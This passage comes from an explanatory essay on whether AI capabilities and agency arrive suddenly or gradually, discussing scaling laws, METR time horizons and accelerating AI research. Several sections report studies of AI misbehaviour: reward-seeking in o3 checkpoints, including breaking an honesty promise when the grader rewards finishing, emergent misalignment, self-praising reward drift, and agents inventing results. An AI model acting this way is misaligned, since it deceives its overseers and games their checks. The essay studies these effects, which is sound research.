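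If every skill takes up the same room in the network, n is proportional to the network's size N, so the error is proportional to N^−α. This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve that researchers observe when they scale up language models. The table uses α = 1, so the second skill comes up a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on.

| Skills learned | Share of cases that need a missing skill |
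|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

A network can learn each skill abruptly while its overall performance improves smoothly, because after the first few skills, no single one makes a visible difference. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on hundreds of separate puzzles that came up at different frequencies. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, while their average error fell smoothly. In real language models, the researchers found that some individual predictions improved suddenly and others gradually, and suggested that the gradual ones drew on many skills.

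The derivation assumes that how often skills are needed follows a power law, and doesn't explain why. Also, not every skill arrives in one step. Kendiukhov describes research in which models learning new facts quickly formed a rough circuit (a set of connected parts that does one job), which was then refined over a much longer period. The theoretical model's main contribution to the threshold dispute is that a smooth average is poor evidence against sudden changes in particular abilities.

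### Luck between training runs

Two networks with the same design and data can turn out differently, because training starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Rosie Zhao, Naomi Saphra and colleagues, tested networks on adding numbers with more digits than any in the training data. Because of this randomness, some networks had learned a general method and others hadn't, so the results fell into separate clusters. Larger networks were more likely to have learned the method.

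Suppose a failed run scores 10% and a successful one scores 90%.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Score of the median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Medium | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| Large | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Very large | 90% | 82% | 90% |

The average across models of the same size rises fairly steadily with size, but anyone who trains only one model of each size will probably see a leap. The leap in that particular model is real, though the chance of getting such a model changes gradually with size.

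Developers train their largest models only once, so they see one outcome at each size. If a dangerous tendency had a 20% chance of appearing in each run, two generations in a row would lack it 64% of the time. If it then appeared in the third, that might look like a sudden change even though the probability had stayed at 20%.

A model's tendencies can vary between training runs. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times on the same questions in the same order, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The questions were mostly about the model itself. The untrained model always denied having feelings. Some of the trained versions claimed to have them, one type wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another praised its own answers as complete and worth full marks. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and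 letting a model set its own reward probably allows far more drift than ordinary training does.

### When is a jump a phase transition?

Researchers often call these jumps "phase transitions", a term from physics. Water turns to steam abruptly at its boiling point, although the forces between its molecules vary smoothly. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a similar change in a transformer with 3.6 million weights, which is tiny by modern standards. The model learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words, and several statistics about word length and vocabulary shifted at the same point. The usual measure of prediction error did not jump.

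Hong and Hong argue that because their statistics are continuous, the transition can't be the kind of scoring effect Schaeffer and colleagues described. That isn't fully convincing, because a word, like an exact answer in arithmetic, is correct only if every character is right. The statistics also all describe the same words, so their shifting together isn't very surprising. Unlike the work on induction heads and grokking, the study doesn't identify a new mechanism.

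Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object more broadly to equating emergence with abrupt change. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a much simpler description predicts its behaviour. For example, an engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and mass, without following a single molecule. This kind of organisation need not appear abruptly. Krakauer and colleagues list rapid change as only one of five possible signs of emergence. The others are new organisation that comes with size, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of what a system learned on one task to solve another. They would reserve the word for networks that both perform well and have formed a compressed internal representation.

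By this standard, a leap in a benchmark score is weak evidence of emergence by itself. The clock-arithmetic network is a much better example, because it replaced thousands of memorised answers with a few rotating circles. If agency is emergent in this sense, the evidence will be a compact internal mechanism for pursuing goals, which could have formed slowly.

### Sudden and gradual changes in propensity

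All of these examples except Zhong's concern what a network can do. How it tends to behave may change differently, and the two main findings from 2025 and 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Later that year, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner and colleagues produced cleaner versions of the effect by training models on narrow sets of bad advice about topics such as medicine and finance. Up to 40% of their models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They also trained only a very small add-on, which could push the model's internal activity in just one direction, and tracked that direction across checkpoints. The direction turned sharply within a short stretch of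 training. When they amplified the add-on, harmful answers went from rare to common at about the same point.

This looks like a threshold in propensity, with an identifiable change inside the network. But the researchers had to amplify the add-on to see the switch this clearly, so someone watching the model's ordinary answers might have seen a slower rise. The researchers had also deliberately trained the model on harmful examples.

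*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes the automatic grader rewards. Nobody had deliberately trained for this tendency, but a model may learn it during reinforcement learning instead of learning to do what the developers want. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

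To separate them, the researchers took two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If both copies write in the style their grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it correctly identified that party.

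They then applied it to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers, averaged over 14 coding tests, trended upwards during reinforcement learning. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and the company's leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the model could keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish a task.

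| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is a large change, but two checkpoints can't show whether it happened smoothly. The average over 14 tests can't show this either because, as in the quantization model, it could rise smoothly even if each test switched suddenly. Højmark and colleagues found that the trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and they treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some types of situation but not others. Their results are good evidence that reward-seeking increased, but weaker evidence that it increased gradually.

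*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the rise in reward-seeking seen in o3. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in many ways, including how they were trained.

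### How training spreads a trait

Even a constant training pressure can produce a curve that looks sudden. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that traits spread through a model's answers according to an equation that George Price developed to describe natural selection. For a trait that can be read off the answers themselves, the equation is

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

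Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of that answer. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The trait spreads if it tends to appear in rewarded answers, even if the trait itself isn't rewarded, much as long tail feathers can spread among birds because healthy birds have them.

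If an answer either has the trait or doesn't, and a share p of answers have it, the equation becomes

change in p = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ applies to answers with the trait and ω₀ to the others. Suppose each update makes answers with the trait 10% more likely relative to the rest, and 0.1% of answers have it at the start.

| Updates | Answers with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 1% |
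| 50 | 11% |
| 75 | 56% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 125 | 99% |

This is the logistic curve again, with training updates on the horizontal axis. The trait goes from rare to common in about 50 updates, although the selection pressure stays constant and no new mechanism forms. The equation also implies that selection can't spread a trait that no answer shows, as Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. So when reinforcement learning amplifies a tendency, a precursor must already exist, though it may be extremely rare. If it appeared in 0.1% of answers, a tester who read 100 answers would miss it about nine times out of ten.

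Soubki and colleagues also tested the equation on a small language model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a suggestion from "another person", and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed nearly every wrong suggestion in the final test. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns more reward than guessing at random. The equation closely matched the change throughout training.

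Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the same question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change the pressure responsible instead of training against each symptom. The researchers checked it against experiments with different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

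One such pressure may come from the variety of the training tasks. A trick that wins one game is reinforced only when that game comes up, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on every task. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking likelier, and explores this with a toy model in which reward-seeking dominates after training if task variety exceeds a threshold. When task variety and the initial frequency of reward-seeking are both plotted on logarithmic axes, the threshold is roughly a straight line. So if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety of the tasks by some fixed factor is enough to make it dominate anyway. If real training works like this, a developer could cross the threshold by adding new kinds of tasks, without making the model larger. This might also explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differed, but nobody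 has tested that.

### Is agency one skill or many?

An agent that completes a month-long project has to plan, keep track of what it has done, notice mistakes, use tools and know when to ask for help. Each of these abilities probably consists of many smaller skills. If so, the quantization model suggests that average competence at long tasks will rise smoothly, even if the agent learns each smaller skill abruptly. Success on a particular project could still come suddenly, when the agent learns the last skill that project requires.

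The alternative is a single general mechanism, such as one that compares the current situation with a goal and picks an action to close the gap. Induction heads show that one small mechanism can improve performance on almost everything. But a mechanism that useful should appear early, since training tends to add the most frequently needed skills first, so today's models may already have a simple version. Anyone who expects it to appear late has to explain the delay. It might depend on parts that take a long time to form, or ordinary text might rarely require it. In the second case, the growing use of reinforcement learning on long tasks could produce it quickly.

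A model's tendencies could be simpler than its abilities. Turner and colleagues changed a model's behaviour across many subjects by pushing its internal activity in a single direction, which drew on abilities the model already had. An agent could therefore acquire the skills for working alone one at a time over years, then change what it uses them for within a few hundred training steps.

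## What do measurements of unaided work show?

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the time horizon, the best-known measure of how much an AI agent can do without help. METR's chart of it is the main evidence that competence at long tasks has risen smoothly. Both critics and METR itself have questioned almost every step in turning the raw results into a smooth line.

### How METR measures a time horizon

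*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for version 1.1 of METR's test, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software.

1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, usually about four attempts per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one engineer took two hours and another took eight, the task counts as four hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate.
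2. An AI agent receives the same instructions and attempts each task several times without help. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. How long the agent takes makes no difference.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here P is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is how much each doubling of the task's length lowers the agent's chances.

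4. The time horizon is the length at which P is 50%. The left side is then zero, so log₂(t) = α/β, and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

For example, an agent with α = 4.2 and β = 0.7 would have these chances:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| About 4 hours | 20% |
| About 17 hours | 6% |

Its time horizon is 64 minutes at 50% and 16 minutes at 80%.

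An agent with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours, however long the agent itself takes. The horizon measures competence at tasks that somebody else set, not initiative. An agent with a ten-minute horizon might start jobs that nobody wanted, even if one with a month-long horizon did nothing until someone gave it a job.

### From two seconds to half a day

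The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for the two Claude Opus models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
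| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The last model METR added to this series was Claude Mythos, in May 2026. The rows come from two versions of the test, so they aren't strictly comparable. When METR changed versions, its estimate for the November 2023 release of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four.

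The doubling time of seven months came from METR's original paper in March 2025, which covered models released since 2019. With version 1.1, in January 2026, the doubling time was about four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, put it at about 3.6 months in November 2026. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a month of full-time work would take a little over two years at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one.

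The pace of progress increased gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the horizon, the length of task AI can complete unaided, had doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be much faster, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

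### Is the straight line built into the method?

Steady doubling looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, argues that this line follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve. On a test with one task at each length of 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, each extra task that a model solves roughly doubles its horizon, so a model that solves one more than its predecessor will land close to the line.

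This explains the size of the steps but not their timing. METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the steady pace is a real finding. If a model had solved six more of these imaginary tasks than its predecessor, its horizon would have risen about 64-fold, and the chart would have shown a leap. The exponential trend also doesn't depend on the logistic curve, since other reasonable curves produce it too.

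shash42 has a stronger point about which models and tasks are on the chart. METR mostly adds models that it expects to set a record, and developers are actively trying to improve at this kind of task. The line therefore describes progress at something that several rich companies are working hard on. It may not describe abilities that nobody is training for.

A smooth line is also weak evidence about what happens inside the models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two different curves to AI results on mathematical puzzles. Both curves gave broadly similar horizons and much the same ranking of the models. The paper concludes that horizons summarise performance on a particular benchmark and don't measure a mechanism. METR's chart neither proves nor refutes the claim that one of these models acquired a new general mechanism.

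### Are equal multiples equal steps?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. They then let the relation between difficulty and the time humans take have any shape, as long as longer tasks were never easier on average.

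The relation between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour was only slightly harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did on all 12 of their measures. The improvement was greatest for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the time of GPT-4.

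A model's time horizon can jump without a jump in its ability. If a model can only just manage two-minute tasks, a small improvement will let it complete most half-hour tasks, and its horizon will quickly double almost four times. The model would have changed little, although a journalist could reasonably write that AI had leapt from two minutes to half an hour.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's smooth line may therefore be better evidence of a steady rise in general skill at software tasks than of a steady rise in the length of task that AI can do.

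Nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond about 30 hours, where the current tasks end. Difficulty might level off again between a week and a month, in which case time horizons would shoot up while ability rose steadily. If difficulty rose steeply instead, progress would seem to stall. Depending on the year, people could then cite METR's chart as evidence for either a threshold or steady growth.

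### How exact are the numbers?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the times people took to complete tasks, which METR treats as exact. These times come from a few attempts per task, and METR excludes failed attempts. If slower engineers tend to give up, averaging only the successful attempts makes a task look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

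The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the trend line shifts without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows with task length. That could happen if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data. If so, the longest tasks would look too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than published.

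Individual estimates have become much less certain as models have improved. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test has few very long tasks, that the times people need for those tasks are more often guesses, and that the best models already solve nearly everything in the test. According to METR's progress report for February 2026, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that results are also becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

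The uncertainty range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans about 3.6 doublings, or nearly 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. A model could be six months ahead of the trend or six months behind it, and the test might not show the difference. METR's chart rules out an enormous leap in competence at software tasks up to 2026, but a discontinuity worth less than a year of progress could go undetected.

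METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) warns that a model's horizons at 20%, 50% and 80% success aren't independent, because two numbers, α and β, determine the whole fitted curve. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it does no worse on short tasks. METR also cautions against converting a horizon directly into a gain in research speed. That would require knowing how long a person spends prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, and measuring this would take something like screen recordings.

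### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

The formula for the horizon, 2^(α/β), suggests one way this could happen. If α rises steadily while β stays the same, the horizon grows exponentially. But β falls if developers make long tasks less hard relative to short ones. In this table, α stays at 4.2 while β falls in equal steps.

| β | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 64 minutes |
| 0.6 | 2 hours |
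| 0.5 | 6 hours |
| 0.4 | 24 hours |
| 0.3 | 273 hours, or 7 working weeks |
| 0.2 | about 17 working years |

The first step doubles the horizon, and the last one multiplies it by 128. At zero, task length would no longer matter, so the horizon would be infinite. Getting better at correcting mistakes could have this effect, as it does in the earlier model of compounding errors.

β appears to have fallen in published figures, but the fall may be mostly noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was four times its 80% horizon. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, a ratio of 14, which implies a β about half as large. But METR found that giving every model the same β predicts results better, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this.

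*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that applying a fixed 50% standard to tasks of every length probably understates progress towards human level, because people also fail more often at longer tasks. One could instead look for the length at which AI stops doing as well as people. If AI matched people at every length, its horizon by this measure would be infinite, even though it had only reached human level.

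Past data can't show which growth curve is right. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to the results from version 1.1. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. For example, one forecast might have a doubling every four months, while another has a first doubling of four months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before. Four doublings take 16 months on the first forecast and just under 14 on the second, a difference that is hard to detect with intervals as wide as METR's. But at 40 months, the first forecast gives ten doublings, while the second reaches infinity.

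### Work that is harder to score

METR's original tasks come with a program that checks the result, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be checked this way. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It didn't find a speed-up on a fourth test, in which models had no access to external tools, but it had too little earlier data to be sure. The speed-up may not extend to work that only a person can judge.

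Kinniment and colleagues therefore added more open-ended tasks, and much longer ones, to METR's November 2026 update. They found that models are still weaker when they have to use judgment without quick feedback. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

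The same gap appears when companies look at their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. The extrapolation implies that by September 2026, the best models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of almost 27 hours. By Naam's figures, the task length is about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data and about nine minutes in Google's.

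The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam inferred the newest models' horizons from another index instead of using measured ones, and the 80% horizon is the less reliable one. Some jobs that employees give to AI may be impossible, whereas METR checks whether people can do its tasks. Employees may also give better models harder jobs, which would hide progress. Even so, these objections would have to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold, and some of it is surely real. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's tasks are well defined, while in real work it is often unclear what needs doing. An agent doing such work has to be able to work out what the task is as well as complete it.

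Results from other fields give little support for extending the smooth trend beyond software. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success, both at understanding videos and across a wide range of jobs. Horizons in some other fields do follow a similar trend, but a critic in Transformer, a newsletter about AI, considers this weak confirmation. Many of the human times behind those horizons are also guesses, and developers train hard for the same benchmarks.

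### A change of speed at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, presents evidence that the company's progress had accelerated. METR had access to internal data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, as Ho, Denain and colleagues explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025). Two models that both score zero on a hard test can therefore still get different ratings from their results on easier ones.

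METR found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the comparison period as the previous twelve months, while *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup. METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research is probably the main reason progress is still this fast.

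Readers can't check that conclusion properly. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help competitors. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. One Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation too.

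METR found that the index was rising faster, rather than that it had made a one-time jump. It has recently risen by about 29 points a year, about 1.9 times the old rate of 15, which puts it 14 points above the old trend after one year. A single jump of 14 points would produce the same gap at that point, but later models would stay 14 points above the old trend instead of moving further from it. In either case, Anthropic was less than a year ahead of its old trend by October 2026, far short of the discontinuities that AI Impacts looked for.

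Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone are consistent with a single leap at Claude Mythos and the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that account, because they continue along a steeper line. But a leap and a change of speed could both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before also fits the data well. The error bars are large, so dprkay allows that the whole pattern might be noise. There is good evidence that a leap isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule one out.

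If AI did double the speed of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves both through better methods and through more computing power for training. If better methods account for the whole acceleration, they have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

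rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If labour and computing power are equally important and computing power stays the same, discovering methods twice as fast takes four times the labour, and three times as fast takes nine times. Cotra also allows for the easy ideas running out and arrives at very roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold. The exact number depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance, but the calculation shows how a large change in the work AI does can produce a much smaller change in overall progress.

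This acceleration began while people were still running the research, before AI had fully automated it. METR had criticised an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 for overlooking that possibility. The acceleration fits Shah's expectation of a feedback loop that strengthens by degrees, though it doesn't show where the loop leads. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. The speed doubled without a shortage of computing power, which counts against the idea that such shortages slow progress early. They could still slow it later, when far more AI labour is competing for the same chips.

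## Can new training methods or added software make an existing model act on its own?

People can change how a model acts long after pre-training ends by wrapping it in new software, training it further, or connecting it to more accounts. METR's chart gives each model a single time horizon, so it doesn't show how such changes affect a model's competence after release. If one of these changes had a large enough effect, agency could jump without anyone building a bigger model, and a forecast based on pre-training computation would miss it.

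### The agency overhang

*The Agency Overhang*, an essay from soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, sets out this worry. Ruthenis used the same phrase for a surplus of computation, but here it means a surplus of ability. The argument has four steps:

1. Language models already do many short mental tasks better than people.
2. They also have planning ability that they don't normally use. Software can draw it out by splitting the work into separate prompts for planning, acting and checking.
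3. Sooner or later someone will close the gap between thinking and doing, through a scaffold, a new training method or plain scaling.
4. The resulting system will combine its existing abilities with the power to carry out long plans. The change could take weeks or months, or happen suddenly during training.

Because of the third step, the argument holds even if a particular method fails. The step also complicates safety testing, because a model that is harmless by itself might be dangerous in a scaffold that somebody writes a year later. Scaffolds need little computing power and work with almost any model, and a model that programs well might improve its own scaffold.

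The essay recommended halting the training of more powerful models, since each one widens the gap, and studying agents built from weaker ones such as GPT-3. Others wondered whether the many attempts to build agents would gradually close the gap. One answer at the time was that none of those attempts had worked, so the gap had not narrowed.

### What happened to AutoGPT

The developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 to break it into sub-tasks, work on them with tools such as a web browser, and decide what to do next. Around the same time, the investor Yohei Nakajima built a similar program, BabyAGI. According to Fortune (2023), Nakajima had wondered whether GPT-4 could run an entire company.

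*GAIA* (Mialon et al., 2023) tested AI assistants on 466 questions that people answered correctly 92% of the time. Most required some browsing, file reading or calculation. AutoGPT did badly on questions that took roughly five to ten steps, and even on the easiest questions it compared poorly with GPT-4 using no tools. GPT-4 did better when a person chose its tools, and it sometimes backtracked or reworded a search that had failed. So GPT-4 had some of the skills that the overhang argument attributed to it, but AutoGPT didn't reliably get it to use them.

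Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* describes how agents typically failed. They repeated the same sub-task because they couldn't tell when to step back, or they invented a result and got stuck because nothing corrected them. AutoGPT let GPT-4 take more steps without making each step more reliable, so the chance of failure grew with the length of the task. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right and can't repair mistakes finishes a 30-step job 4% of the time. At 95% it finishes 21% of the time, and at 99%, 74%.

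A scaffold can add checks, such as having three copies of a model vote on every step. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and success on the 30-step job rises from 4% to about 43%. But the job costs three times as much, and voting helps far less when the copies make the same mistakes, as copies of one model tend to do. *Why don't we currently have AI agents* warns that the cost of such checks can quickly become unmanageable. One reply there proposed having a person approve or correct every step. That would make the agent more reliable but remove most of its autonomy. The corrections could later serve as training data.

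### Would prompting have revealed agency?

In 2025 Ruthenis suggested a different reason for the lack of good agents, namely that language models had probably never learned agency. People found early on that asking a model to think step by step improved its reasoning, but nobody had found a similar prompt, such as telling a model to be obsessed with its goal, that worked for agency. If pre-training taught agency, Ruthenis argued, prompting should have drawn it out of some model by then, probably GPT-4. Ruthenis left about a 20% chance that the ability was there and that the next simple trick would release it.

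A commenter replied that the comparison supported the opposite conclusion. Asking a model to think step by step had produced only short chains of reasoning. Long chains, in which a model explores many possibilities and learns from its dead ends, appeared only after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Once they existed, about a thousand worked examples were enough to bring out the same kind of reasoning in other models. Before the reinforcement learning, a tester relying on prompts would have concluded that models couldn't reason this way.

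The commenter argued that an ability can have two thresholds. At one scale, a little training brings it out, and at a much larger scale a prompt is enough. Between the two, the model has the ability, but a prompt alone doesn't bring it out. Ruthenis replied that there had been early signs of long reasoning but none of agency, and saw no reason why the second threshold should be so high.

The disagreement depends on how likely a prompt is to reveal an ability that a model has. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that a model has learned agency. Failing to find it by prompting should lower that estimate to 9% if prompting would reveal learned agency 90% of the time, but only to 41% if prompting would reveal it 30% of the time.

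An earlier experiment by METR (2024) suggests that prompting was a weak test. METR ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same simple loop on 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering questions. The base model, prompted with examples of how an agent behaves, succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded 30% of the time. METR had spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, so better prompting might have narrowed the gap. Even so, the further training made about as much difference as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold.

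### Training in the loop

A scaffold, the software added around a model, does not change the model's weights or habits, so its effect ends when it is removed. Reinforcement learning on long tasks changes the weights, so the model keeps its new habits in a different scaffold.

Suppose a model goes back to fix its mistakes in only 5% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 40% of the time, and the others 10%. About 17% of the successful attempts will then include backtracking. If training makes the model behave as it did in its successful attempts, and the success rates stay the same, the habit spreads like this:

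| Round of training | Attempts with backtracking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 93% |

Models have learned to backtrack without anyone programming it or describing it in a prompt. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), says that models trained on problems with checkable answers spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning, including going back and forth to work things out. The same training can make an agent better at fixing errors, so it can finish longer tasks.

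Developers soon trained models specifically to act. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes ChatGPT agent as a new "agentic model" in the same family as o3, with a browser, a terminal and access to outside data, so OpenAI did more than add software to an existing chatbot. By February 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had nearly exhausted even METR's expanded set of tasks.

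Ruthenis's inference was a poor forecast. Language models learned to pursue assigned goals through long tasks soon after Ruthenis argued that they hadn't learned agency. The narrower claim, that pre-training alone doesn't teach agency, is harder to settle. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that later training mostly draws out what a base model already contains. In mathematics, reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems improved models more than training on millions of worked examples. This supports the idea that the ability was already there but doesn't prove it, because a model can attempt each problem many times and may learn something new from doing so. Ruthenis could also reply that working through tasks with clear answers isn't the kind of agency at issue, and agents remain weaker where success is hard to check.

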